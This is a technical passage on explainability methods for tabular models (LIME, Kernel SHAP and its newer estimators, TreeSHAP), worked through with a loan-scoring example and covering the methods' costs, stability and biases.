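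**With standardized columns**, which the library uses when the analyst turns binning off, a coefficient is the change in prediction per standard deviation. Income's coefficient is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 and debt's is −0.05 × 10 = −0.5, whether income is in dollars or thousands. Both are the same for every applicant because they are the model's slopes, not the contributions of a particular income or debt.

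**With raw columns**, units affect both the coefficients and the distances. An income coefficient of 0.02 per thousand dollars becomes 0.00002 per dollar. Take an artificial row whose income differs from the applicant's by 2 thousand dollars and whose debt differs by 1 thousand. With both columns in thousands, its weight is 0.11 at the default kernel width for two columns. If income is in dollars instead, the difference becomes 2,000 and the weight is effectively zero, as it is for nearly every other artificial row. Widening the kernel a thousandfold would restore the weights, but debt would then have almost no effect on which rows count as close. The official library avoids this problem, but hand-written versions may not. *Interpretable Machine Learning with LIME*, a tutorial that builds the method from scratch, warns that the kernel width needs special attention if the data are not standardized.

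Even in standardized units, the width determines how large a neighbourhood the slope describes. Suppose a model's output is the square of one bell-shaped, standardized column, and the row to explain has the value 1.5, where the true slope is 3. If that is the only column, LIME's coefficient converges to 1.92. Adding 19 columns that the model ignores lowers it to 0.24, because the default width grows with the number of columns and the fit gives more weight to the other side of the curve. The library has an option to centre the artificial rows on the row being explained instead of on the column means, which would give 3 in both cases.

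Garreau and von Luxburg trained a nonlinear model on wine data and found that a coefficient could change sign as the width varied. Default widths differ between software packages. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular* sets the width to 25, while the official library's default is about 3.4 for 20 columns. If those columns are binned, a width of 25 gives a weight of 0.98 even to a sample that falls in a different bin from the explained row in every column. The R version documented by tidymodels measures closeness by Gower distance, which divides each numerical difference by the column's range and so removes the units.

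### How much the answer varies between runs

LIME draws new artificial rows on each run, so two explanations of the same prediction can differ. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out that the default settings add a second source of randomness, because LIME picks a bin and then draws a value inside it.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured the effect by explaining each row 20 times, with 1,000 artificial rows each time. They compared the top five features in each pair of runs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. An index of 0.80 means the lists share four or five features, and 0.18 means they share one or two.

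| Model and data | LIME, 1,000 rows | S-LIME | Cap on S-LIME's rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, breast cancer (30 features) | 0.80 | 0.84 | 10,000 |
| Support-vector machine, breast cancer | 0.18 | 0.67 | 100,000 |
| Recurrent network, sepsis (600 inputs) | 0.34 | 0.99 | 100,000 |

The support-vector result comes from a single patient, and the other two are averages over 50. S-LIME is the proposed remedy. Before LIME adds each feature, S-LIME tests whether a fresh sample would probably reverse the choice between the two best candidates. If so, it calculates how many more rows it needs and starts again. Sampling is capped because two equally important features could otherwise keep it going forever. At the caps, the standard job would take 10 million or 100 million evaluations.

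These figures probably overstate the instability that users of the current library see. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, so the default of 5,000 rows gives less than half the noise of 1,000. Zhou and colleagues also selected features with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, and the library now uses it only on request. The lasso is itself unstable. When they tested it on three independent features weighted 1, 0.75 and 0.7, with no noise in the outcome, about 20% of runs on 1,000 rows picked the third feature before the second.

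An analyst can check stability by running LIME several times on the same prediction. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, propose one index that measures whether runs select the same features and another that measures whether the confidence intervals of their coefficients overlap. They tried both on a credit model with 20 features, trained on data from Italian lenders. Ten runs took about ten seconds on a laptop. For the same applicant, one choice of kernel width and penalty gave consistent explanations, while a poor choice gave different explanations on each run. On another credit dataset, *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) measured a coefficient stability of 65% for the official library with bins, 63% without bins, and 72% for its own implementation.

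The kernel can also be too narrow. *GLIME* (2023) traces much of LIME's instability to weights so small that the penalty term dominates the regression. Its proposed sampler draws more rows near the one being explained and needs far fewer samples to overcome this problem. The problem matters less for binned tables at the default kernel width, where no weight falls below 0.41.

### Correlated columns

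The default sampler draws every column independently. As Garreau and von Luxburg put it, features may be highly correlated in the training data, but "there is no trace of it in the resulting sampling". If the loan data include the column "income copy", about three quarters of the artificial rows put the applicant in two different income bins at once. The explanation then depends on how the model treats such impossible applicants:

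| Model | Income | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 × income − 0.05 × debt | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.01 × income + 0.01 × copy − 0.05 × debt | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1.02 × income − 1.00 × copy − 0.05 × debt | 34.0 | −33.3 |

As with permutation importance, an auditor can at least tell which of the two columns the formula uses. But unrealistic rows also make it easier to deceive the auditor. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack in which a biased model detects artificial rows and gives unbiased predictions for them.

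DLIME avoids artificial rows by clustering the training data and fitting the surrogate to real rows near the one being explained. This keeps the correlations and gives the same answer every time. But it requires access to training data, and *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that the approximation may be bad in regions with few training rows. Another approach is to train a generative network to produce more realistic artificial rows. Zhou and colleagues list this as a defence against the attack.

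### Whether the surrogate fits

An explanation can be stable across repeated runs and still describe the model badly. *ABLE* (2025) therefore calls for both stability and fidelity, which means the surrogate should match the model's behaviour near the row being explained. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), repeated runs of ordinary LIME gave almost identical coefficients on most datasets. On California housing data, however, the linear surrogate explained only 30% of the variance in the model's predictions for the artificial rows, while a surrogate built from a neural decision tree explained 96%.

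The stability result and Zhou and colleagues' findings can both hold because they use different measures. The 2026 paper compares whole lists of coefficients, which can be nearly identical even if two small coefficients swap places and change the top five. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) also samples closer to the row and fits a curve made of connected straight pieces. Its surrogate had significantly lower error than LIME's on every dataset and classifier tested. Both variants are harder to read than LIME because they use a tree or a bent curve instead of a short list of coefficients.

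### The case for LIME

LIME's output is short enough to give to an applicant, for example "income above 63, +0.67; debt below 13, +0.87". LIME works with any model that returns numerical predictions. An outsider can use it without the training data, because the library accepts summary statistics of the columns instead.

The surrogate can also estimate the effect of a small change in an input. Visani and colleagues describe an applicant who asks how many points an extra €5,000 a year would add to their credit score. In the loan model, an extra 5 thousand dollars is a quarter of a standard deviation, so with binning off the surrogate predicts an increase of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. With binning on, it would predict no change unless the raise moved the applicant into another bin.

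LIME also returns the share of variance that the surrogate explains, which measures its fit and requires no extra model evaluations. A lender who saw a share of 30% would know not to send the applicant that explanation.

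## Kernel SHAP and other sampling estimates of Shapley values

LIME's coefficients for the loan applicant add up to 1.53, although the gap between this applicant's score and the average is only 1.1. Shapley values always add up to this gap. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a regression much like LIME's returns Shapley values if its weights are chosen differently. They called this method Kernel SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It works on any model and needs only predictions, but it needs a great many of them.

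### What makes exact computation hard

Each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions in the Shapley formula, so 20 features have about a million coalitions and 30 have about a billion. In some models, such as a weighted sum, a feature changes the output by the same amount whichever coalition it joins, so one coalition is enough to find its Shapley value.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, worked out which models allow such shortcuts. They proved that, if the features are independent, an efficient algorithm for computing the model's expected value (its average prediction over all possible rows) gives an efficient algorithm for computing the Shapley values, and vice versa.

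The Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the expected value, so anyone who has all of them can find the expected value by subtraction. The other half of the proof, which computes Shapley values from expected values, starts with yes/no features. Suppose each feature's probability p of matching the explained row is increased to (p + z)/(1 + z) for some positive number z. With n features, the new expected value multiplied by (1 + z)ⁿ is a polynomial in z whose coefficient on zᵏ is the total of v(S) over all coalitions of size k. Computing the expected value for n + 1 different values of z therefore gives enough equations to solve for these totals. The Shapley formula weights coalitions only by their size, so it needs only these totals, computed once with the feature of interest fixed at the explained row's value and once with it fixed at the other value.

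Shapley values are easy to compute for linear regressions and decision trees because these models' expected values are too. Van den Broeck and colleagues found that computing Shapley values is #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) activations. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. The sigmoid causes the difficulty, so an analyst can avoid it by explaining a logistic regression's log-odds instead of its probability.

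Conditional Shapley values, which fill in absent features with plausible values, are even harder to compute exactly. Van den Broeck and colleagues found that exact computation is intractable even for linear regression when the features follow a naive Bayes distribution, one of the simplest distributions with dependent features. All these results apply only to exact computation and don't rule out good estimates.

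### The procedure

To explain one row, Kernel SHAP takes these steps:

1. Draw a sample of coalitions.
2. For each coalition, make one artificial row per background row. Features in the coalition keep the values of the row being explained, and the others take the background row's values.
3. Average the model's predictions over these artificial rows. This average is the coalition's value, v(S).
4. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the averages from zeros and ones marking which features were present. The coefficients are the attributions.

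A coalition of s features out of d gets the weight

w(s) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ],

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression with these weights and no penalty term recovers the Shapley values when it includes every coalition. For the empty and the full coalition the formula divides by zero, so their weights are infinite and the regression has to fit both exactly. In practice, the software fixes the intercept at the average prediction over the background data and forces the coefficients to add up to the difference between the explained prediction and that average.

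In the earlier example with features A and B, the output was 0 with neither, 4 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 10 with both. The two single-feature coalitions get equal weight, so the regression finds the coefficients a and b that add up to 10 and make (4 − a)² + (2 − b)² as small as possible. This sum is smallest when both errors are equal, which gives a = 6 and b = 4. These are the Shapley values found earlier by averaging over the two orders.

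With 20 features, Kernel SHAP gives a coalition of one feature 48,620 times the weight of a coalition of ten. There are far more coalitions of ten, but the 40 coalitions with exactly one feature present or exactly one absent still have about 30% of the total weight. LIME's weights instead fall steadily with each mismatch. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights were chosen heuristically, so its coefficients need not add up to the gap.

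Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values so that the distribution of the absent features depends on the values of the present ones, but they then assume that features are independent to make the computation practical. Kernel SHAP as described above therefore estimates marginal Shapley values.

### The loan example

For a weighted sum with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the attribution as the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. The applicant with an income of 80 and a debt of 10 gets

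- income: 0.02 × (80 − 50) = 0.6
- debt: −0.05 × (10 − 20) = 0.5.

These add up to 1.1, and income ranks first, whereas LIME put debt first. Adding the column "income copy" gives the following attributions for the three models that score every real applicant identically:

| Model | Income | Copy | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 × income − 0.05 × debt | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 × income + 0.01 × copy − 0.05 × debt | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
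| 1.02 × income − 1.00 × copy − 0.05 × debt | 30.6 | −30 | 0.5 |

A copy that the model does not use gets an attribution of zero, as Sundararajan and Najmi require for their fairness check. In every model, the attributions for income and its copy add up to 0.6, so an analyst who knows that the two columns are duplicates can sum them and get a sensible answer. Someone who sees only the third model's 30.6 for income might conclude that income outweighs debt 60 to one. As with permutation importance and LIME, the large numbers come from evaluating the model on impossible applicants.

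### What the standard job costs

The number of model evaluations is

coalitions × background rows × rows to explain.

Kernel SHAP uses 2d + 2,048 coalitions by default, according to the documentation of SHAP, a widely used Python library. For 20 features this is 2,088, or about 0.2% of all coalitions. The standard job then takes 2,088 × 100 × 1,000 = 208.8 million evaluations, about 42 times as many as LIME and 2,000 times as many as permutation importance. These evaluations take 58 hours at a millisecond each, or more than six years at a second each. With a single baseline instead of 100 background rows, the job takes 2.09 million evaluations, fewer than LIME. Tree ensembles have much faster exact algorithms, and some models output their own attributions.

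Since version 0.47.0, the library has by default kept only the top ten features for each explained row. In a table with 20 features, at least ten so get a zero whether or not the model uses them, and the rest have to add up to the whole gap between the row's prediction and the average prediction. An auditor therefore can't take a zero as proof that the model ignored a sensitive column. The analyst can ask for all 20 features instead.

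### How large the background needs to be

The same documentation suggests using the whole training set as background for small problems. For larger ones, it suggests a single reference row or a k-means summary, which replaces each group of similar rows with its centre. RDocumentation, a site that hosts manuals for the R language, recommends up to 500 training rows, or a single row if the data have a natural "off" value. With 500 background rows, the standard job would take more than a billion evaluations.

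With a single baseline row, the attributions add up to the difference from that row's prediction instead of from the average prediction. Using the average row as the baseline gives the same attributions as the full background if the model is a weighted sum, but not if it is curved. Suppose a lender subtracts a penalty of ((debt − 20)/10)² from each score, so that unusually low and unusually high debts both lower the score. The average debt is 20 and the average penalty is 1. An applicant with a debt of 20 has no penalty, so debt gets an attribution of +1 against the full background but zero against the average row. With any single baseline, a feature that has the same value in the explained row and the baseline always gets zero, however much the model relies on it.

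K-means keeps more of the spread, and using ten centres instead of 100 rows would reduce the standard job to 20.9 million evaluations. But k-means still discards the spread within each group, so the estimated penalty for unusual debts would be too small on average.

A random sample of rows has no systematic error of this kind, but it adds noise. In the loan model, income's attribution depends on the average income in the background. With 100 random rows, the standard error of that average is 20/√100 = 2 thousand dollars, so the standard error of income's attribution is 0.02 × 2 = 0.04. For debt it is 0.05. Income's attribution is only 0.1 larger than debt's, so about 6% of random backgrounds of this size would put debt first. With ten rows, about 31% would. Drawing more coalitions does not reduce this noise. The noise matters less when comparing applicants, because in a weighted sum a given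 background shifts every applicant's income attribution by the same amount.

### Averaging over random orderings

Another method applies the definition of the Shapley value more directly. It averages each feature's contribution over a random sample of the orders in which features can join, instead of over all of them.

SHAP includes this method as its permutation explainer, which is unrelated to permutation importance. It runs through each order forwards and then backwards. Each such cycle takes 2 × (d + 1) coalitions, each averaged over the background, and an older way of calling the explainer uses ten cycles by default. With 20 features, ten cycles take 420 coalitions, and the standard job takes 42 million evaluations, a fifth as many as Kernel SHAP.

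A single cycle gives exact values if no more than two features interact at a time. Each pass credits the interaction between two features to whichever joins second, so a forward and a backward pass split it equally. Interactions among three or more features need more orders. The R function *permshap* also pairs forward and backward passes.

Lundberg and Lee reported that Kernel SHAP needs fewer evaluations than random orderings for similar accuracy. In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) found that this advantage depends on the number of features. They compared estimators on 15 tasks, ten with 13 to 20 features and five with 64 to 111. The features were table columns in most tasks, and words or image patches in the rest. With 2,048 coalitions, Kernel SHAP had the lower error on all ten smaller tasks, and random orderings did on all five larger ones. Their version of Kernel SHAP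 lacked paired sampling, an improvement that some packages use by default.

Sampling may not be worthwhile for small tables and fast models. In an older run published as SHAP's *Benchmark XGBoost explanations*, explaining predictions for about 1,000 people in census data took 19 seconds with random orderings and 77 seconds when going through every coalition. The R package *kernelshap* computes exact values by default for up to eight features.

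### Getting more from each coalition

Newer estimators are designed to give a smaller error with the same number of coalitions. The table below uses results from Rundel and colleagues. Each entry is the typical size of the error vector as a percentage of the size of the vector of exact attributions. The paper reports squared errors, so the table gives their square roots. In the task with 20 features, the explained predictions come from the tabular foundation model TabPFN-3 on the credit dataset Credit-G. In the task with 111 features, they come from a tree ensemble.

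| Estimator | 20 features, 256 coalitions | 20 features, 2,048 coalitions | 111 features, 2,048 coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random orderings | 15% | 4.6% | 12% |
| Kernel SHAP, unpaired | 13% | 3.9% | 15% |
| Leverage SHAP | 5.7% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Regression MSR | 15% | 2.4% | 16% |
| OddSHAP | 5.7% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| ShapleyOG | 4.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Paired sampling, which Covert and Lee studied in 2021, evaluates every sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign between them. The even part contributes nothing to the Shapley values, and it cancels out within each pair. The manual for the R package *kernelshap* cites Covert and Lee as evidence that paired sampling is better than standard sampling, and the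 package's maintainer, ModelOriented, has since removed the unpaired option. Software that uses paired sampling should therefore give smaller errors than the table shows for Kernel SHAP. The package also keeps sampling until the estimated standard errors are small compared with the spread of the attributions, so it uses fewer coalitions for rows that are easier to estimate.

Leverage SHAP uses the same regression as Kernel SHAP but draws pairs of coalitions without replacement, so it never evaluates the same pair twice. It draws them according to their leverage, a measure of how strongly one data point can affect a regression's fit. In this regression, every coalition size has the same total leverage. With 20 features, sizes 1 and 19 together therefore get about a tenth of the draws instead of the 30% that Kernel SHAP's weights would give them, and mid-sized coalitions get more. Musco and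 Witter, who proposed the method, proved that for d features, a number of coalitions roughly proportional to d log d is enough to bring the regression's error close to its minimum. The guarantee is weaker for models with strong interactions, because even the best linear fit to their coalition values is poor. On Credit-G, Leverage SHAP's error was less than half that of unpaired Kernel SHAP at both budgets, though the experiment does not show how much of this improvement came from pairing alone.

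The other estimators replace the linear regression with a more flexible surrogate, a stand-in for the value function whose Shapley values are easy to compute. Regression MSR fits boosted decision trees to the sampled coalition values and computes the trees' Shapley values with a fast exact algorithm. *ShaplEIG* notes that estimates from tree surrogates alone could still be wrong even if the trees were fitted to every coalition. Regression MSR therefore uses the same sampled coalitions to estimate the Shapley values of the trees' errors, and adds these as a correction. It did well on several of the smaller tasks with large budgets. In the table, however, it did no better than random orderings or unpaired Kernel SHAP on Credit-G with 256 coalitions or on the task with 111 features, possibly because the trees had too little data.

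Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* that many of these estimators, including Kernel SHAP, share one formula for the main part of their error. It depends only on how the method samples coalitions and how far its surrogate is from the true value function. For a fixed surrogate, the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of sampled coalitions, so halving the error takes four times as many. A better-fitting surrogate reduces the error because it leaves less for sampling to estimate. Liu and colleagues' own estimator, EASE, fits a first surrogate to a pilot sample, then samples more heavily where that surrogate is likely to be wrong. In their tests, it had a lower error than existing estimators with the same number of evaluations.

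PolySHAP adds products of features to Kernel SHAP's regression so the surrogate can represent interactions. Twenty features have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and 111 features have 6,105 pairs, more than the 2,048 coalitions in the table could determine. With paired sampling, the pair terms don't improve the estimate, because the part of a pairwise interaction that a linear regression can't fit is the same for a coalition and its complement, and so cancels out. Rundel and colleagues did not include PolySHAP in their comparison.

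Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP is based on the same observation. It fits only odd terms to the odd part of the value function, which halves both the number of candidate terms and the number of data points in the regression. This makes it practical to include interactions among three features, without fitting any terms for pairs. With 111 features, its error was 2.9%, compared with 4.1% for Leverage SHAP.

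### Choosing coalitions adaptively

All the estimators in the table except ShapleyOG use a sampling rule fixed before any predictions are computed. *ShaplEIG* chooses each coalition based on earlier results. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty along with each estimate. The process treats coalitions as similar if they differ in few features, and learns from the data how much each feature matters for this similarity. At every step, the method evaluates the coalition that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values, then refits the process. It is intended for cases where evaluating each coalition takes a lot of computation, such as when the model must be retrained every time.

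The repeated refitting is slow. Rundel and colleagues needed up to 23 hours for one run of 2,048 coalitions, not counting the model evaluations. Their faster version, ShapleyOG, uses a Gaussian process for the odd part only and selects coalitions in pairs. It refits the process only when the number of coalitions reaches a power of two and makes quick updates in between. This made it 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG, with about the same accuracy on average.

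Overall, ShapleyOG had the lowest error at every budget and needed up to about half as many coalitions as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. However, Leverage SHAP beat it on a forest-fire dataset with 13 features, and OddSHAP beat it on some small tasks with large budgets. Rundel and colleagues do not know how these tasks differ from the rest.

Choosing coalitions adaptively saves time only if evaluating the coalitions it avoids would have taken longer than the choosing. When evaluating a coalition took 0.01 seconds, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner. At 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG had the lower average error for the same total time, with budgets of up to several thousand coalitions. In the standard job, a coalition takes 100 predictions, so a model that needs a millisecond per prediction reaches that 0.1 seconds.

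At that speed, 2,048 coalitions take 205 seconds per explained row. ShapleyOG's own computation took another 41 seconds in a task with 16 features and 84 seconds in the one with 111. On Credit-G, interpolating between the published errors suggests that OddSHAP would need about 20% more coalitions to match ShapleyOG, or another 40 seconds, so neither has a clear advantage. With 111 features, OddSHAP was still less accurate after twice as many coalitions, which would take another 205 seconds, so ShapleyOG is clearly faster. These times assume that the model evaluates one coalition after another. If it can process thousands of rows in parallel, methods that can submit all their coalitions at once would have an advantage.

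### Dividing the budget between coalitions and background rows

A more accurate estimator helps little if the background is noisy. In the loan example, a random background of 100 rows gives standard errors of 0.04 and 0.05, about 8% of the size of the attributions. Unpaired Kernel SHAP with 2,048 coalitions has a smaller error on Credit-G, 3.9%, though the comparison is rough because the two percentages come from different models. TabPFN-3 accepts missing values, so Rundel and colleagues evaluated most of its tasks, including Credit-G, without background rows.

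Still, the figures suggest that Leverage SHAP would be more accurate with fewer coalitions and more background rows, for the same number of predictions. Averaging 2,048 coalitions over 100 background rows takes 204,800 predictions per explained row, as does averaging 256 coalitions over 800 rows. If the two sources of error are independent, Leverage SHAP's combined error would be about 8.4% with the first split and 6.4% with the second. For unpaired Kernel SHAP, the same change would raise the combined error from about 9% to 13%, because its estimates are poor with only 256 coalitions.

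## SHAP for tree ensembles

Many tabular models are tree ensembles, such as random forests and the boosted trees built by XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Kernel SHAP treats them like any other model, but an explainer that uses the trees' split rules can compute exact Shapley values, often in under a second for 1,000 rows.

### Why a single leaf is easy

A decision tree sends each row through a series of splits to a leaf, whose value is the prediction. The prediction can therefore be written as a sum over all the leaves, where each leaf adds its value if the row reaches it and zero otherwise. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) shows that an explainer can treat each path from root to leaf separately and add up the results, because the Shapley values of a sum of functions are the sums of each function's Shapley values. An ensemble adds up or averages its trees'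 predictions, so the same method applies with more leaves.

A feature that is not on a leaf's path gets no attribution from that leaf. A path with six splits involves at most six features, which form at most 64 coalitions, even if the table has hundreds of columns.

Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, work through a leaf from a medical model. The leaf has the value 4, and its path has three splits. The explainer compares the patient with a single baseline row:

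| Split on the path | Patient | Baseline | Passes the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age below 55 | 35 | 60 | Only with the patient's age |
| Sugar at least 75 | 60 | 80 | Only with the baseline's sugar |
| Cholesterol below 210 | 200 | 180 | With either value |

A mixture of the two rows reaches the leaf only if age is present and sugar is absent. If age joins the coalition before sugar, age adds 4 and sugar then subtracts 4. If sugar joins first, neither feature changes the output. Averaging over the two orders gives age +2, sugar −2 and cholesterol 0.

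In general, suppose a mixed row reaches a leaf of value w only if a particular features are present and b others are absent. Each of the a features then gets

w / [ a × C(a + b, a) ],

and each of the b features gets

−w / [ b × C(a + b, b) ],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If both rows fail the same split, no mixture of them reaches the leaf, and it contributes nothing. The explainer never has to list the coalitions.

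### Two sources of replacement values

Background SHAP repeats this calculation for every row of a background dataset and averages the results. This gives the marginal Shapley values that Kernel SHAP estimates, without the error from sampling coalitions.

Path-dependent SHAP needs no background data because it uses the number of training rows that reached each node, which tree libraries store. When a split uses an absent feature, the explainer follows both branches and weights them by these counts. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced fast algorithms for both versions. TreeSHAP can refer to either, but here it means the paper's path-dependent algorithm, the kind that XGBoost and LightGBM provide.

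Suppose the lender replaces the weighted sum with a simple rule that gives a score of 1 to applicants with an income above 50 and a debt below 20, and 0 to everyone else. Suppose also that income and debt are now correlated, with these counts among 100 training applicants:

| | Debt below 20 | Debt 20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Income above 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Income 50 or less | 10 | 40 |

The average score is 0.4. The applicant with an income of 80 and a debt of 10 scores 1, so the attributions must add up to the difference, 0.6. Only one leaf has a nonzero value, and its path contains one split on income and one on debt.

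Suppose background SHAP uses all 100 applicants as the background. Forty of them fail both splits, so a mixed row reaches the leaf only if it has both values from the applicant being explained, and each feature gets 0.5. Ten fail only the income split, so income gets 1, and ten fail only the debt split, so debt gets 1. The other 40 pass both splits and contribute nothing. Averaged over the background, income's attribution is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3, and debt's is also 0.3.

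The path-dependent result depends on the order of the tree's splits. If the tree splits on income first, it records that half of the applicants pass that split and that 80% of those also have a debt below 20. The tree has no debt split on its low-income side, so it stores no debt counts there. Path-dependent SHAP in effect applies the 80% to low-income applicants too, although the true figure for them is 20%. The result is the same as if 40% of the background failed only the income split and 10% failed both. Income gets 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.45, and debt gets 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15. If the tree splits on debt first, the two values are swapped.

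| Method | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Background SHAP, either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Path-dependent SHAP, income split first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent SHAP, debt split first | 0.15 | 0.45 |

### Same predictions, different attributions

The two trees give every possible applicant the same score, yet path-dependent SHAP makes income three times as important as debt in one and a third as important in the other. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) constructed a similar pair of trees that fit the data about equally well but had different top-ranked features for a non-negligible share of the data. They point out that US law requires lenders to tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision. If a lender used path-dependent SHAP to identify those factors, the answer could depend on the order of the splits.

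Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that path-dependent values may not converge to the marginal Shapley values even with unlimited data. Filom and colleagues found that these values do not converge to conditional Shapley values either. In the loan example, when only income is present, the income-first tree uses plausible debts because it has debt counts for high earners. When only debt is present, it averages over all incomes, whatever the applicant's debt. The result mixes the two definitions, and the split order determines which one applies to each feature.

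Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, evaluate path-dependent SHAP as an estimate of conditional values. They trace its errors to the assumption that the probabilities along a path can be multiplied, and find a large bias in simulations with dependent features.

If income and debt were independent, 50% of both high and low earners would have a debt below 20, and both versions would give the same attributions for either tree. An ensemble can also cancel out some of the distortion. In the loan example, the average path-dependent attributions would both be 0.3 if the ensemble had equal numbers of income-first and debt-first trees, but the numbers may not be equal.

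Lundberg and colleagues wanted to stop a tree's layout from affecting how much credit each feature gets. An earlier method by Saabas followed the explained row down the tree and credited each change in the average prediction to the feature at that split. If income and debt were independent and half of the applicants passed each split, the average in the income-first tree would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 at the income split and then to 1 at the debt split. Saabas's method would therefore give income 0.25 and debt 0.5, even though the rule treats them alike. TreeSHAP averages over both orders of the features and gives each 0.375. But if the features are correlated, TreeSHAP's credits depend on the layout again because it uses the counts stored in the tree.

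Both versions give zero to a column that no tree splits on, so an auditor can use either to check whether the model uses a forbidden column. Background SHAP is safer for comparing the sizes of attributions among correlated columns because it depends only on the model's predictions and the background rows.

Background SHAP is also easier to adapt to other output scales. The trees of a boosted classifier usually add up to log-odds, and the leaf-by-leaf calculation relies on that sum, so it does not work for probabilities or the model's loss. Lundberg and colleagues developed their background algorithm for these cases. It compares the explained row with one background row at a time and rescales the attributions, which makes them approximate.

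### What path-dependent SHAP costs

TreeSHAP's running time grows in proportion to

n × T × L × D²,

where n is the number of rows to explain, T the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree, and D the maximum depth, meaning the number of splits on the longest path. The number of columns does not appear in the formula. With 100 trees of depth 6 and 64 leaves each, the standard job takes about 1,000 × 100 × 64 × 36 = 230 million elementary steps.

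Each of these steps is much smaller than a model evaluation. A single prediction from this ensemble takes about 600 steps, because a row passes through six splits in each of 100 trees. Kernel SHAP's 208.8 million evaluations would therefore take about 125 billion steps, over 500 times as many as TreeSHAP. This comparison is rough because the formula ignores constant factors.

In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues compared TreeSHAP with Kernel SHAP and with IME, which samples random feature orders. They used a kidney-disease model with 333 features and required the standard deviation between runs to be below 1% of the tenth-largest feature's impact. They calculated that the sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time to explain the whole dataset, and more than three years to measure interactions between pairs of features. Newer estimators need far fewer coalitions for the same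 accuracy, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. TreeSHAP still has an advantage because it gives the same result on every run.

A newer method removes most of the effect of depth. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, replace the sum over coalitions with an integral. They imagine that every other feature joins the coalition independently with probability p, work out the average effect of adding feature i, and then average over all values of p from 0 to 1. This gives the Shapley value. If each feature appears only once on a leaf's path, feature i's share from that leaf is

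r × (qᵢ − 1) × ∫₀¹ Π (1 − p + p × qⱼ) dp,

where the product runs over the other features on the path. Here r is the leaf's value multiplied by the share of training rows that reached it. If the explained row passes the split on feature j, qⱼ is 1 divided by the share of training rows at that split that also passed it. Otherwise qⱼ is zero.

In the income-first loan tree, r is 0.4, q for income is 1/0.5 = 2, and q for debt is 1/0.8 = 1.25. Income therefore gets

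0.4 × (2 − 1) × ∫₀¹ (1 + 0.25p) dp = 0.4 × 1.125 = 0.45,

the same as before. The function inside the integral is a straight line, so its average equals its value at p = 0.5, and there is no need to evaluate it anywhere else. With more features on the path, the function is a polynomial, and a standard technique called Gauss–Legendre quadrature finds its exact average from a few well-chosen points. The number of points needed is half the number of distinct features on the path, rounded up. In the experiments, eight points were always enough to reach the rounding limit of the computer's arithmetic, even with 48 features on a path.

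Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu explained 1,000 rows for each of 12 XGBoost models. On an Intel Xeon E5-2698 v4 processor, their new method was 1.06 to 10.59 times faster than XGBoost's existing TreeSHAP, with a median of 3.84. On an Nvidia V100 graphics card (GPU), it was 1.84 to 6.95 times faster than GPUTreeSHAP, the existing GPU version. The smallest gain on the CPU was for a housing model that TreeSHAP already explained in three milliseconds. The largest was for an image model with trees up to 52 levels deep, where the time fell from 8.3 seconds to 0.8. On this type of model, the new method stayed accurate beyond a depth of 32, where rounding errors stopped TreeSHAP's attributions from adding up correctly.

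According to its release notes, dated 17 June 2026, XGBoost 3.3.0 replaces the old TreeSHAP code with the new method. The SHAP library calls XGBoost's own code for path-dependent explanations of XGBoost models, so its users get the faster method by upgrading XGBoost. The definition of the values stays the same, so they still depend on the order of the splits.

*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of integral for a wider class of models, in which each feature contributes a factor to a product. The method calculates in advance how many points will keep the error below a chosen limit. An error limit helps most when a model uses a huge number of features at once. For a survival model with 396,065 features, an explanation took 0.36 seconds on a GPU with an error limit of one in a million, and the exact calculation took 311 seconds. Trees gain less from an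 error limit because few features appear on any one path, and a path with 16 distinct features needs only eight points for an exact answer.

### Background SHAP for large datasets

The older algorithm for background SHAP compares every explained row with every background row. Its running time grows in proportion to

n × m × T × L × D,

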